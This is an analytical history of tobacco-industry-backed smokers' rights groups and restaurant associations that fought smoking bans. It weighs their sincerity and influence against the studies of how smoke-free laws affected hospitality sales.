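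Health groups had expected and prepared for a fight. The San Francisco Examiner's *Bar Smoking Ban Still Controversial* (1998) reported that the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the Lung Association worked alongside doctors, nurses and the state Labor Federation. BREATH, a program with a state contract to help carry out the law, ran newspaper advertisements listing bars that supported the law. *Eliminating smoking in bars, restaurants, and gaming clubs in California* (2001) gives BREATH's goals as easing the change for owners, building public support and defeating the industry's efforts against the law.

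Magzamen and Glantz (2001), in *The new battleground*, credit the law's survival to the health groups' success in presenting it as protection for workers. That argument helped, as did early tax figures showing no loss of sales in small bars. But the Assembly heard the same argument and still voted for repeal, so the law also needed a few senators who controlled the committees and were not persuaded by the coasters.

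### Compliance and public opinion

Stand-alone bars complied with the law less than bars attached to restaurants did. After four weeks, Dian Kiser of BREATH estimated that as many as 90 percent of bars attached to restaurants were complying and that perhaps 70 percent of stand-alone bars were trying to. Kiser's job was to make the law work, so those figures may have been optimistic. In December the alliance's press release *California Bar Smoking Ban One Year Later* (1998) cited a state survey in which 52.5 percent of owners and employees at stand-alone bars said they were not complying. The alliance chose a number that suited it, but people rarely claim falsely to be breaking the law, so smoking probably continued in about half of the stand-alone bars.

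Weak enforcement made this easy. Fines started at $100, and before the law took effect, a Sutter County official announced that the county would not issue any. The alliance publicized such statements and the names of owners who refused to comply. *Restaurant, bar owners still allow smoking* (1998), a Washington Post story that ran in The Michigan Daily, described the tavern owners as "egged on" by the group. If enough owners ignored the law, the alliance could tell legislators that it was unworkable, and Humber was making that argument by December.

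Bar customers took a more favorable view of the ban than the news coverage suggested. In February and March 1998, Field Research polled 1,001 Californians who had been to a bar in the past year. The trade site Hotel Online reported that 59 percent supported the law and 39 percent disapproved, and that three quarters of the smokers said they were complying. Yet most editorials and published letters in California opposed the law, and news stories quoted individual critics far more often than individual supporters.

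Bar owners and staff seem to have come to support the ban later. California Healthline's *Most California Bar Employees, Customers Support State Smoking Ban, Report Finds* describes a survey of 650 of them, in which about 75 percent supported it. The state health department commissioned the survey, which would have missed any owner whom the ban had driven out of business. Even so, the result is striking because the alliance had presented this group as close to revolt.

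### Did company money make the members insincere?

The alliance's defenders said it gave a voice to people who already held these views. "You can't make this stuff up," Auxier told the Los Angeles Times. "Either they're with you or they're not." He said he would have liked more money from the cigarette companies, since the alliance was representing their customers. Dave Berryhill, who owned a bar in Redondo Beach, said owners would have fought the ban even without the alliance, but that its help made it easier to mobilize.

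They were largely right about sincerity. A bar owner could fear losing customers without any prompting from Philip Morris. The alliance reported in *Opposition to California Smoking Ban Update* (1998) that a San Diego union local of hotel and restaurant workers was asking for repeal because its members feared for their jobs, even as the state Labor Federation defended the ban to protect workers' health. The Field poll also suggests real discontent. Only 26 percent of the bar patrons surveyed were smokers, so at least a third of those who disapproved of the law must have been nonsmokers.

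But legislators also needed to know how many people felt this way and how strongly, and the alliance's money distorted the evidence on both. The alliance paid for the recruiters who produced the membership figure and for the coasters that let customers lobby the legislature without leaving the bar. Keenan called the alliance "the only group on our side" and said the owners had no lobbyists. The owners had more help in Sacramento than Keenan seems to have realized, because Philip Morris's lobbyist had written the previous year's repeal language.

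Members could be sincere and still have no say in what the alliance did in their name. The bar owners showed more commitment than the millions on the mailing list, because many of them gave up their time, held meetings and risked fines.

### How much the alliance achieved

Givel (2007), in *Consent and counter-mobilization*, treats the alliance as the industry's counter-mobilization against health groups, which had organized people against smoking through lobbying and public education. The industry combined ordinary lobbying with what Givel calls consent engineering, in which specialists mold public opinion to support the policy their client wants. This approach is associated with the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays and the political scientist Harold Lasswell. The health groups had no national front group. Givel concludes that the alliance's efforts to weaken regulations and taxes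 worked only in some campaigns.

Fallin and colleagues judge the American groups more harshly than Givel does, calling them "ineffectual," but the two assessments are closer than they sound. Fallin and colleagues are referring mainly to local smoke-free laws, while Givel looks at a wider range of fights, including taxes, where smokers had more allies.

The alliance's best claim to a national success came in 1998, when it ran advertisements against Senator John McCain's tobacco bill, which would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad Campaign* (1998) announced an advertisement in reply, which suggests that health groups took the threat seriously. The bill died, but the cigarette companies also fought it, with far more money, and it might have failed without opposition from any smokers' group.

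The alliance was on the winning side in California once, in 1996, and smoking in the state's bars remained legal for one more year. That delay was valuable to a cigarette company, but it was a poor return for $42 million and a claimed 3 million members. "Ineffectual" is a fair description of the American groups as a defense against smoking bans.

### Exposure and the end of the money

The alliance did not keep its backing secret for long. In 1994 it left the names of its corporate funders off its materials, but in May of that year the journalist Peter Stone wrote in *National Journal* that it was "increasingly looking like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller". Its tax filings later showed how much it received. By the end of 1998 the alliance acknowledged in its own press releases that three cigarette manufacturers supported it "on behalf of their consumers". The internal documents also showed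 that the idea for the alliance had come from Philip Morris, which the alliance had not volunteered.

Harold Burson, the public relations firm's founder, told *The Australian* that to his knowledge the firm had never started a group "where the funding sponsorship was unknown", according to SourceWatch's *Harold Burson*. That was reasonably accurate for the alliance in 1998, but much less so in 1994, when it recruited smokers in Chicago bars.

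The Los Angeles Times published an account of the alliance in January 1998 that embarrassed the group, but it kept campaigning in California for the rest of the year. The loss of Philip Morris's support was harder to survive, and in July 1999 Humber wrote to Lorillard asking for money.

By February 2000 all three companies had withdrawn. California Healthline's *John McCain* reported that the alliance was planning to spend about $25,000 on advertisements in Virginia against McCain, then running for president, and that the companies disavowed the advertisements. A dollar each from 1% of the alliance's 3 million members would have covered the cost.

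## Smokers' groups in Europe and Australia, and why few smokers joined

The National Smokers Alliance claimed 3 million names. In Europe, cigarette companies had trouble finding even a few hundred smokers who would pay to join a group, and they knew this by 1981, long before the alliance began. For *We will speak as the smoker*, Smith and Malone (2007) reviewed about 1,100 internal industry documents and found smokers' rights groups that the companies had created or planned in at least 26 countries. Some of the planned groups may never have formed. The study excludes North America, but Canada had a company-backed group, the Smokers' Freedom Society, from 1986, according to NSRA's *Tobacco industry front groups in Canada*.

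### How the companies built FOREST

The British group FOREST (Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco) started in 1979 and is still running. By its own account, it began when someone at Reading station told Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, a retired air chief marshal, to put out his pipe. But TobaccoTactics' *History of Forest* cites a confidential industry document according to which Foxley-Norris wrote to British American Tobacco in 1978 asking for a paid job running a consumers' association for smokers. The company's staff replied that the industry had been thinking about such a body for some time and that his ideas were much like its own.

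Both stories may be true, since he could have resented being told to put out his pipe and also wanted a salary. But the tobacco companies had their own plans, which they pursued through their trade body, the Tobacco Advisory Council. The council's minutes from November 1978 record a plan for a group that the industry would closely control but that would look independent enough to be believed. The companies paid FOREST's start-up costs. A month before the launch, the council discussed what to tell reporters, and its chairman suggested saying that the council knew about FOREST but had no connection with it.

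Foxley-Norris hoped that members would eventually fund the group, and FOREST asked the public to join for £1 a year. Its advertising campaign cost about £70 for each new member, which would have taken 70 years of membership fees to recover. A drive among tobacco industry workers also failed. FOREST then invited 10,000 cigarette retailers, and four joined. This result is the most damning because the retailers had a financial reason to join, whatever they thought about smoking.

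By 1981 FOREST was practically inactive, and some companies wondered whether to keep paying for it. They kept paying partly because they feared its collapse would look like proof that the public was turning against smoking. In return for new money, they required FOREST to restructure and replace its chief executive, Geoffrey Evans. Under the new plan, individual members were desirable but not essential.

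The public relations agency Good Relations drew up the plan and was to deal with FOREST almost daily on the industry's behalf. It was also to write the job specification for the new director. Once Stephen Eyres had the job, the agency prepared briefings for him, along with questions and answers that defined FOREST's position on the critical issues. The Tobacco Advisory Council's public relations committee accepted that FOREST needed a good deal of independence, but noted that this "would ultimately be controlled by the industry's funding".

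FOREST has long replied that the companies don't appoint its staff or formally direct its work. The companies rarely needed to give orders, because the directors already agreed with them. Eyres came from the Freedom Association, a right-wing pressure group. His successor, Chris Tame, was a libertarian who didn't smoke. Tame's opinions were almost certainly sincere, but he lost the job in 1995, after the industry became uneasy about his approach.

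Smith and Malone report that tobacco companies gave FOREST £26,000 in 1991 and as much as £265,862 in 1995. The 1991 figure may not include every company, since it would hardly have paid for an office and staff. In January 2000 Simon Clark, FOREST's current director, told a parliamentary committee that 96 percent of its £250,000 budget came from the industry, which left about £10,000 from everyone else. The next year, FOREST campaigned against Customs and Excise, the tax authority, and lost one company's funding as a result. FOREST cites this as evidence of its independence, and it is some evidence, but it also shows that a group with hardly any other income could lose funding by acting independently.

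### What the companies wanted from a group without members

The companies kept funding FOREST because it could say things they could not. A manufacturer that disputed the dangers of smoking had to think about lawsuits and its reputation. Eyres's report for 1985 described FOREST's strength as its ability to comment quickly "without the inhibitions of product liability and commercial criteria".

The industry also expected to look more moderate beside a more aggressive ally. A 1983 document linked FOREST's success to becoming "an aggressive and intemperate adversary", on the theory that editors and politicians would pay more attention to an extreme tone. FOREST accused the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) of "verbal terrorism" in 1993, and Tame wrote of "health fascism". TobaccoTactics describes these attacks as a model for Project Sunrise, a program that Philip Morris began in 1996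 to divide health campaigners, partly by portraying them as extremists.

FOREST could do all this without many smokers, because it needed only a telephone, a few articulate staff and a name that reporters would remember. It "retained" people to write letters to local newspapers, which suggests that it could not count on enough smokers to write without being asked.

The 1983 document was titled *Is Forest exportable?* In 1984 a publicity report announced that a "personal freedom advocate", apparently Eyres, would visit Australia. The Smokers' Rights Party, registered in Australia in 2013, used the electoral system to get around the lack of active supporters. Senate rules at the time let a small party decide in advance where its votes would go if it was eliminated, and the party directed its votes to David Leyonhjelm of the libertarian Liberal Democratic Party.

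The Smokers' Rights Party said it took no tobacco money, although Leyonhjelm's party received at least $35,000 from Philip Morris in 2013–14. After Australia abolished that system of preferences in 2016, the party fielded only one candidate at the next election. The electoral commission deregistered it in 2017 because it had not answered an official notice.

### Why smokers stayed away

The groups claimed to represent smokers, but in an Italian survey that Smith and Malone cite, 72.2 percent of smokers wanted more state regulation of smoking in public, and 1.7 percent said they would join a smokers' rights group.

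In a country with 10 million smokers, the 1.7 percent would be 170,000 people, which is plenty for a pressure group. But telling a pollster that you would join is much easier than joining, and FOREST's experience suggests that most of them would not have joined. The 72.2 percent was the bigger problem, because it meant that a politician who asked smokers directly would hear the opposite of what the group was telling him.

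Smith and Malone attribute the failure mainly to how smokers saw themselves. Many wanted to quit, so they had little reason to fight for a right to keep smoking. Others were happy to smoke but thought it reasonable to step outside. Few thought of themselves as "smokers" the way people think of themselves as Catholics or trade unionists. They were often somewhat embarrassed by smoking, and it gave them little in common with other smokers.

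Tobacco companies' own advertising made it harder to recruit smokers. For decades, it had shown the smoker as independent and in control, like the Marlboro cowboy, but the smokers' rights groups asked the same customers to see themselves as victims of discrimination. Anyone who had believed the advertisements would find that role humiliating. In The Independent's *All this hype! It's enough to make you light up*, a columnist who smoked found FOREST absurd and mocked its slogan, "The voice of the smoker, 24 hours a day".

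FOREST's own staff felt some of the awkwardness. In a 1990s profile in The Independent, two of them refused to be photographed smoking in case people accused them of promoting cigarettes. A third did not smoke and joked that he had resisted "peer pressure and the blandishments of the industry".

Another explanation applies to almost any pressure group. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that people have little reason to pay for a benefit they will receive anyway. If FOREST had kept smoking legal in pubs, every smoker who went to them would have gained, including those who never sent in their pound. This probably accounts for much of the low membership among smokers who agreed with FOREST. It cannot account for the Italian result, because most of the Italian smokers wanted more regulation.

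Some smokers had a grievance and were willing to press it. FOREST took up the cause of 60 smokers on the London to Brighton railway line, who had lost something specific that they used every day. Some committed activists also held harder views than the industry. FORCES, a smokers' rights group with an international following, never accepted that secondhand smoke was harmful, even after the cigarette companies had publicly said it was. Such people are hard to dismiss as industry mouthpieces, but there were not very many of them.

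### Is there a right to smoke?

The groups often argued that smokers had a right to smoke because smoking was legal. This does not follow, because an activity is legal if the law does not forbid it, while a right obliges other people to allow the activity, or at least to have a very good reason for stopping it. Playing the trumpet is legal, but nobody has a right to play it in a hospital ward at night. Legislators also often change what is legal, so an activity's current legality cannot by itself show that restricting it would be wrong.

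This is a good answer to the slogan but not to the best case for smokers, which starts from the principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. That case does not need a special right to smoke. The government must justify interfering when an informed adult wants to risk his own health, and it is not enough to say that the risk is foolish.

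Mill's principle supports a ban on smoking in offices and restaurants, because a waiter who needs his wages has not freely consented to breathe secondhand smoke. FOREST therefore had to dispute the evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful, as its president, Lord Harris, was still doing in the mid-2000s. The liberty argument justified smoking almost anywhere if the smoke was harmless, but otherwise only where nobody else had to breathe it, or perhaps in a private club whose members and staff had all freely agreed to it.

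Smokers have a much better argument against bans outdoors. When a Leeds hospital trust announced in 2020 that it would ban smoking throughout its grounds, Clark said that smoking in the open air threatened nobody else's health and that many people took comfort from a cigarette in stressful situations. He proposed sheltered smoking areas away from the entrances. A hospital may have other reasons for a ban, such as helping patients to quit, but secondhand smoke is a much weaker reason outdoors than inside a restaurant.

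Addiction is the most serious problem for the liberty argument. A choice made at 15 and regretted at 40 is a poor example of informed consent. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because smokers can want to quit without wanting the state to make them. Addiction also gives the government stronger grounds for keeping people from starting than for punishing those who already smoke.

### Standing without members

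Legislators and businesses often listened to these groups without asking how many members they had. Smith and Malone found that smokers' groups in the Nordic countries became official participants in government consultations. Nordic governments routinely ask the organizations affected by a proposal for comments, and to take part a group needs an address and a plausible claim to represent someone. In Germany, Lufthansa reversed a smoking ban. An airline can change its policy because a few good customers complain, so the reversal is weak evidence of what most passengers wanted.

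The groups also helped turn debates about smoke into debates about smokers, as the industry had wanted since 1978. This may have been their most valuable service to the companies. FOREST's counterparts often said that courtesy made laws unnecessary, an idea the companies were also promoting to restaurants and hotels.

It is harder to say whether all this delayed smoke-free laws. Tobacco Reporter's *Rebel with a cause*, a friendly article in a trade magazine, argues that British smokers would have been much worse off without FOREST's "consistent, rational voice". Ireland gives some reason for doubt, because it made its workplaces smoke-free in March 2004, six years before FOREST opened a branch there, and the United Kingdom soon did the same. Scotland's ban came in 2006, and those in Wales, Northern Ireland and England in 2007. If FOREST caused the whole gap between Ireland and England, it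 delayed the English ban by a little over three years, but the two countries' governments and parliamentary timetables also differed. In the decisive vote of February 2006, members of Parliament could vote as they wished and still chose a ban that included pubs and private clubs.

### FOREST since the smoking ban

FOREST's next large campaign was against plain packaging, which replaces a cigarette brand's colors and logos with a standard design. TobaccoTactics' *Forest* reports that the group's income rose from £175,000 in 2010 to £346,000 in 2012, the year of the government's consultation. About 95 percent of the 2012 income came from tobacco companies. FOREST said that 235,000 people had signed against plain packaging, but critics questioned whether the signatures were legitimate. Supporters could also send their member of Parliament a ready-made letter with one click. Parliament approved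 plain packaging in 2015.

The group did not always disclose its part in a campaign. In 2011 the television chef Antony Worrall Thompson, a patron of FOREST, launched a petition on the government's website to relax the smoking ban in pubs. The petition page did not mention FOREST, but Clark later wrote that he had spoken to Worrall Thompson and that the chef had agreed to submit it.

Tobacco companies still provide most of FOREST's money. Until February 2024 its website named British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Gallaher (owned by Japan Tobacco) as supporters, but FOREST now says only that most of its money comes from "UK-based tobacco companies". Because FOREST admits this, the term "front group" fits it less well than it did in 1979, when its backers were discussing how to deny the connection. Other groups' ties to the industry can be harder to see. TobaccoTactics' *Lobby Groups*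 lists Factasia, which was formed in Hong Kong in 2013 to represent smokers' rights and says it does not speak for the industry.

FOREST opened a Brussels office in 2017 and continues to lobby in Ireland, where it asked the finance minister to freeze tobacco duty in autumn 2025, according to FOREST's newsletter. Its main recent campaign was against Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill. From January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, however old they are, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. The ban applies to sellers and to adults who buy for someone in that group. It does not punish smoking itself, but Mill would probably still have objected, because he thought bans on selling alcohol infringed the buyer's liberty.

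The law gave FOREST its strongest argument in years, because it will treat two adults born a day apart differently for the rest of their lives. FOREST relied heavily on polls. In one described in Tobacco Reporter, 60 percent agreed that people who may drive, join the army, buy alcohol and vote at 18 should also be allowed to buy tobacco. The wording encourages agreement by listing the other freedoms first. In February 2026 FOREST wrote to members of the House of Lords proposing a minimum age of 21 instead. That may have been sensible bargaining, but it meant no longer defending the freedom of 18-year-olds to buy tobacco, which FOREST had used the poll to support.

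The bill became law in April, as ADPH's *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (2026) reported. FOREST had complained that the House of Commons committee examining it invited neither consumers nor the tobacco industry to give evidence. The industry had been losing access for years. According to an ASH report from the early 2010s, ministers had explicitly excluded the industry from work on England's tobacco control plan. By 2025 FOREST could not get a hearing either, even though it claimed to represent consumers.

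The number of smokers had also fallen. *A smokefree UK is within our reach* (Blackman, 2026) reports that fewer than one in ten people in Britain smoke, compared with almost half in the 1970s. The new law also lets everyone who can already legally buy cigarettes keep buying them, because the oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it takes effect.

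## Restaurant and bar associations against smoking bans

FOREST struggled to find smokers who would pay £1 a year, but restaurant and bar owners already paid dues to hospitality associations that lobbied for them. These associations had staff, newsletters and members they could call to a hearing. Owners also had more at stake than smokers, who could cope with a ban by stepping outside for five minutes. An owner who lost a fifth of her customers might have to close.

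Politicians also tended to know the owners of pubs and clubs. *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, an interview study from New South Wales, Australia, found that these venues had political influence partly because many prominent local people owned them or had ties to them. One official said people in government saw "no wins, and a lot of potential to lose" in taking on bars. Nearly everyone interviewed also mentioned the venues' political donations, although two political advisers denied that these mattered.

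In an internal paper, Philip Morris called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", because most of these businesses did not sell its cigarettes. The company therefore recruited owners mainly by warning that smoking bans would drive away customers.

### Paying associations and creating new ones

By the early 2000s the tobacco industry was funding and working with more than 65 hospitality groups in the United States, including state restaurant associations and the National Restaurant Association. Where no existing association would help, tobacco companies created one. In California they set up at least four, including the Sacramento Restaurant and Merchant Association and the California Tavern Association.

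Some groups were partly real and partly created by the tobacco industry. New York's United Restaurant, Hotel and Tavern Association was small and had little influence until tobacco companies funded its growth. It then lobbied under several names, and the industry used it to get around the state's rules on disclosing and limiting lobbying expenses.

The industry also sponsored lawsuits in New York. They overturned restaurant smoking bans that the boards of health in Nassau and Niagara counties had adopted in 1994 and 1998, according to *Tobacco Industry Political Influence and Tobacco Policy Making in New York 1983-1999* (Dearlove and Glantz, 2000). The courts held that the boards had violated the state constitution by considering economics. A board that considered restaurants' financial worries could therefore make its own rule easier to strike down. Other counties became reluctant to act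 through their boards of health.

In Europe, Philip Morris worked through existing organizations. In 1994 it paid $200,000 to International HORECA, an association of hotels, restaurants and cafés. This was less than half of what the National Smokers Alliance paid its president two years later. The payment was good value because HORECA already had members, while the alliance had to recruit its own in bars.

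The associations sometimes wanted secrecy as much as Philip Morris did. In 1993 the company contributed $20,000 to a policy paper by HOTREC, which lobbied European institutions for 12 national hotel and restaurant associations. HOTREC welcomed the help but did not want to be publicly linked to a tobacco company, so it asked for the support to come in the name of Kraft Jacobs Suchard, Philip Morris's food business, or to be kept as discreet as possible. HOTREC was a genuine trade body, but readers of the paper's section on smoking would have been misled about who had helped pay for it.

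### Beverly Hills, 1987

In early 1987 the Beverly Hills City Council voted unanimously to ban smoking in most restaurants, shops and public meetings. Only Aspen, Colorado, had passed a similar law. The ordinance met little opposition at its first vote. By the second, a new group called the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association was fighting it hard, without disclosing that the tobacco industry was behind the group.

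The owners had some reasonable complaints. The council had not consulted them, and it had exempted the city's 16 hotel restaurants because it thought foreign visitors would find the rule confusing. The Los Angeles Times' *Restaurateurs Sue* reported that the association, which then had 41 members, challenged the law in court as discriminatory against the restaurants that were not exempt. The city's Chamber of Commerce also objected. In May the state Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Declines to Review Smoking Ban in Beverly Hills* (1987).

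The ban took effect on April 3, and within a week the association told the council that restaurants had lost 30 percent of their customers. The Los Angeles Times' *The Region* (1987) reported that the figure came from a survey of about 30 of the city's 125 restaurants. The council replied that it was too early to tell.

Some owners probably did lose a lot of business that week. Time's *Hands Up and Butts Out* reported that business at Mr. Chow, a fashionable Chinese restaurant, fell by 17 percent at first and by 65 percent two nights later. The Hamburger Hamlet in Beverly Hills lost $3,000 in sales, while the chain's branch in nearby West Hollywood gained the same amount. The two Hamburger Hamlet figures are the best early evidence for the owners, because they suggest that customers went to West Hollywood instead.

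But the owners' estimate of 30 percent, made in the first week, was later presented as the effect of the entire ban. The Los Angeles Times (1988) repeated it more than a year later, and the Tobacco Institute used it to alarm owners elsewhere. One of the institute's advertisements read, "What if they passed a law that took away 30% of your business?" The National Cancer Institute (2020) reports that sales-tax data showed a gain of 2.4 percent.

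The tax figures may have included the exempt hotel restaurants, which could have gained customers from the others. Those gains could hide a small loss at the other restaurants, but hardly one of 30 percent. If hotels had a fifth of the city's restaurant sales, they would have needed to more than double their sales to offset a loss that large.

On July 21, less than four months after the ban began, the council allowed smoking indoors again. It required walls between smoking and nonsmoking areas, and separate ventilation in larger restaurants. The association, which now had 60 members, also opposed these requirements because the equipment was expensive and would reduce seating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants Call on Beverly Hills to Soften Restrictions on Smoking*. In April 1988 a council with a newly elected majority dropped the wall requirement and simplified the ventilation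 rules.

No smokers' rights group in California won anything comparable. The tobacco industry came up with the idea for the association, but its members clearly cared about their own costs, since they opposed the ventilation equipment that cigarette companies were promoting as an alternative to bans.

Barry Fogel, who owned the Jacopo's restaurants and had been president of the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, said in a 1994 statement that the association had not existed before the ordinance and that "we were organized by the tobacco industry" (SourceWatch, *Beverly Hills Restaurant Association*). He said the industry helped with the association's legal bills, and Tobacco Institute representatives came to some of its meetings. The industry also flew members by Lear jet to Rancho Mirage, California, to testify against a similar ordinance.

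Fogel regretted his part in it. He said he had learned in 1991 that secondhand smoke caused cancer, and had then banned smoking throughout his restaurants, including the bars and patios. His sales rose. He misremembered the year of the ordinance and the length of the ban, which he gave as five months, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed him.

The association reappeared in 2007 to oppose a ban on outdoor smoking at restaurants, but the ban went ahead. SourceWatch traced a telephone number listed for the association to the home of Rudy Cole, the consultant who had been its acting director 20 years earlier.

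### A long alliance in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Restaurant Association, a trade body with real members, worked with the tobacco industry for more than 20 years. In *Strange bedfellows*, Ritch and Begay (2001) traced the relationship through industry documents, hearing testimony, court papers and private letters. The industry contributed resources, and the association mobilized restaurant owners against state and local smoking bans.

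Much of the fighting took place before local boards of health. In Public Health Post's *Cheryl Sbarra*, a lawyer who advised those boards recalled that the industry "funneled all their money" through the association and other front groups. Their representatives followed her to meetings and frightened owners with talk of bankruptcy. In response, she and her colleagues went around Boston bars in pairs, counting smokers, in what they called "Operation Bar Hop". In some bars that smelled of smoke, only two people were smoking. The count was informal, and she was on one side of the fight, but they were right to ask how much of a bar's trade depended on people smoking inside.

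The association may well have weakened regulation, though it did not stop it. By June 2002, 225 of the state's 351 cities and towns had rules on smoking in restaurants, but only 69 banned it there completely. In *Economic effect of restaurant smoking restrictions on restaurant business in Massachusetts*, Bartosch and Pope (2002) used tax data on restaurant meals from 1992 to 1998 and found no measurable loss of business in towns with strict rules. A statewide law made workplaces, including restaurants and bars, smoke-free in July 2004.

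Ritch and Begay conclude that the association's opposition to every smoking ban reflects its long relationship with the industry. That relationship is probably part of the explanation, but trade associations rarely need to be paid to oppose a rule their members think will cost them money. Tobacco money more likely affected how long and how stubbornly the association fought. The California Restaurant Association also fought smoking rules for years before changing its position in 1990.

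### What smoking bans did to sales

By August 2002, researchers and consultants had produced 97 studies of how smoke-free rules affected restaurants and bars, and many of them contradicted each other. A review of all 97 checked whether the disagreement came from the quality of the work. It applied four tests:

1. Did the study use objective figures, such as tax receipts or employment records?
2. Did it cover the whole period since the law took effect and several years before?
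3. Did it use statistical methods that allow for existing trends and random swings?
4. Did it account for the state of the wider economy?

Twenty-one studies passed all four tests. None of them found that smoke-free laws hurt business, and four found a gain.

The results also varied by funding source. Twenty-nine of the 31 studies with tobacco industry support predicted or reported losses, and none of the 31 passed all four tests. None of the 60 independently funded studies found a loss. The other six studies all reported losses, but the reviewers could not identify their funders. Health researchers might have been slow to publish findings of losses, but cigarette companies had a strong incentive to find and publicize such studies.

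IARC's *Impact of smoke-free policies on businesses, the hospitality sector*, a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, extended the count to 165 studies by January 2008. Of the 49 it judged methodologically sound, 47 found either no effect or a gain. Surveys of owners that had not been peer reviewed were the most likely to report losses, with 25 of 35 doing so.

In the earliest study in IARC's account, from 1994, Glantz and a colleague compared 15 communities in California and Colorado that had smoke-free restaurants with 15 similar nearby communities that did not. They measured restaurant sales as a share of total sales, so that a local recession would not be mistaken for the effect of a smoking ban, and they found no harm. Glantz was a committed anti-smoking campaigner, but other researchers reached similar results in places less friendly to smoking bans. After Lexington,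 Kentucky, in tobacco country, banned smoking in 2004, restaurant employment rose and bar employment did not change. Bar and restaurant employment in neighboring counties did not change either, which counts against the idea that customers had moved across the county line.

A survey from New York City shows how easily owners could mistakenly blame a smoking law for lost business. The city's 1995 law covered restaurants with more than 35 seats, except those that made much of their money from alcohol. Afterward, 35 percent of the restaurants under the law reported that business had fallen, as did 34 percent of the smaller, exempt restaurants and 36 percent of the exempt restaurants with large alcohol sales. Many restaurants were having a bad year, whether or not the law covered them.

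Norwegian surveys help explain why total sales held up. After Norway banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 2004, 42 percent of daily smokers said they went out less, while 18 percent of nonsmokers said they went out more. Because nonsmokers were the larger group, the two changes canceled out, with 12 percent of all adults going out more and 12 percent going out less.

These studies mostly measure whole towns or states, and a stable total can include losses at individual businesses. A bar with many daily smokers may well lose money while a nearby family restaurant gains. The evidence is therefore very strong against the claim that smoking bans ruin the restaurant and bar trade as a whole, but it does not show that every owner who complained was mistaken.

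### Gambling was different

The strongest evidence for owners' fears of lost revenue came from gambling. Delaware's smoking ban covered three horse racing tracks with slot machines. Glantz and colleagues found that the ban had no effect on the machines' revenue, but a later analysis of the same data found a drop of nearly 13 percent in the first year. The later analysis adjusted for all four seasons rather than only winter, and IARC considered its methods more appropriate.

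Something similar happened in the Australian state of Victoria. After it banned smoking in most gambling venues in 2002, spending on gambling machines fell by about 14 percent, based on a comparison with South Australia. A gambler who has to go outside for a cigarette stops playing and may decide not to come back. Gambling control campaigners saw this as a benefit, and researchers found that the ban reduced problem gambling.

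Newer evidence is more favorable to smoke-free casinos, although it comes from campaigners. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Smoke-Free Laws Do Not Harm Business at Restaurants and Bars* (2026) cites casinos in Pennsylvania, Maryland and Ohio. But Pennsylvania's smoke-free rule was a temporary measure during the Covid pandemic, when much else about casinos changed. The same fact sheet has stronger evidence on restaurants and bars. In 11 Missouri cities with smoke-free laws, taxable sales at eating and drinking places rose in eight and did not change in the other three.

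### Were owners deceived, paid or worried?

There is a strong case that the industry deceived owners. The companies paid for studies that predicted losses, and owners heard the results from associations they trusted. A Philip Morris lobbyist reported that the claim of serious economic harm was untrue. Fogel said he had helped lead the Beverly Hills campaign before he knew that secondhand smoke caused cancer. When he later made his restaurants smoke-free, he found that his customers did not leave.

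Money explains the associations' behavior better than the owners'. An association that took a tobacco company's grants and let it help with a position paper had a financial reason not to examine the paper's claims too closely. Most owners received at most some leaflets and legal help from the companies, which would not have been worth risking their restaurants for.

Most of the owners were probably sincerely worried about losing customers. They saw smokers at the bar every night, but they had no way to count the nonsmokers who stayed home because of the smoke and might come in after a ban. Philip Morris made this existing fear worse and paid to organize the owners who had it.

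Years later, some owners still believed the ban had caused losses. In a letter published in the Los Angeles Times under the title *Smoking Policy for Restaurants*, a restaurateur recalled the Beverly Hills ban as "disastrous" and called for a single statewide law. Cigarette companies also wanted statewide rules at the time, as long as they were weak, so the letter may reflect the industry's message as well as the writer's experience.

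### Why owners changed sides

The alliance depended on owners expecting smoking bans to hurt them, and it weakened as they saw the effects of bans. The Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants Call for Smoking Ban in Public Places* reported that many members of California's restaurant association already found nonsmoking sections profitable. The association also worried that workers who had breathed customers' smoke might sue. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights welcomed the association's new support for a ban but predicted that a total ban would fail because the tobacco companies had too much power in the legislature. Four years later, California passed its smoke-free workplace law with the association's support.

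Owners also had less to fear from a ban once neighboring cities had one too, because diners could no longer go there to smoke. By 1994, Los Angeles and West Hollywood had adopted smoking laws, and a Beverly Hills councilman told restaurateurs that their city's ordinance would certainly change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants Weigh Ban on Smoking*. The council still rejected a stricter law after a hotel manager warned that the city's hotels could lose $7 million in revenue. But the Los Angeles Times' *Council Rejects Strict Anti-Smoking Law* reported that council members agreed to lobby neighboring cities for a joint ban that would go further than state law.

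For the same reason, restaurants opposed exemptions for their competitors. In 2006 the Pennsylvania Restaurant Association dropped its long opposition and called for a statewide ban that also covered bars, casinos and private clubs. Its chief executive told the Associated Press that groups in other states had tried to have themselves "unfairly carved out" (The Washington Times, 2006). He said the association had acted out of concern for employees' health, after a new Surgeon General's report. The association may have had both motives, but concern for health alone does not explain the complaint about unfairness.

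Some New Hampshire restaurant owners came to support smoking bans before their association did. The New Hampshire Lodging and Restaurant Association, which had taken money from Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds, opposed a 2001 bill to end smoking in restaurants. NHBR, a business publication in the state, later quoted Shawn Joyce, who ran the Margarita's restaurant chain, calling that opposition "ludicrous". Joyce had banned smoking in all his restaurants because he worried about teenagers in their first jobs, and he wanted a state law to hold his competitors to the same rule.

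New York City made its bars and restaurants smoke-free in March 2003. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Massachusetts Study Adds to Evidence That Smoke-Free Laws Do Not Harm* reported that business receipts, employment and the number of liquor licenses all rose in the following year. James McBratney, president of the Staten Island Restaurant and Tavern Association, was among the owners who dropped their opposition. Other owners were more likely to believe him than a health official because his own business was at risk.

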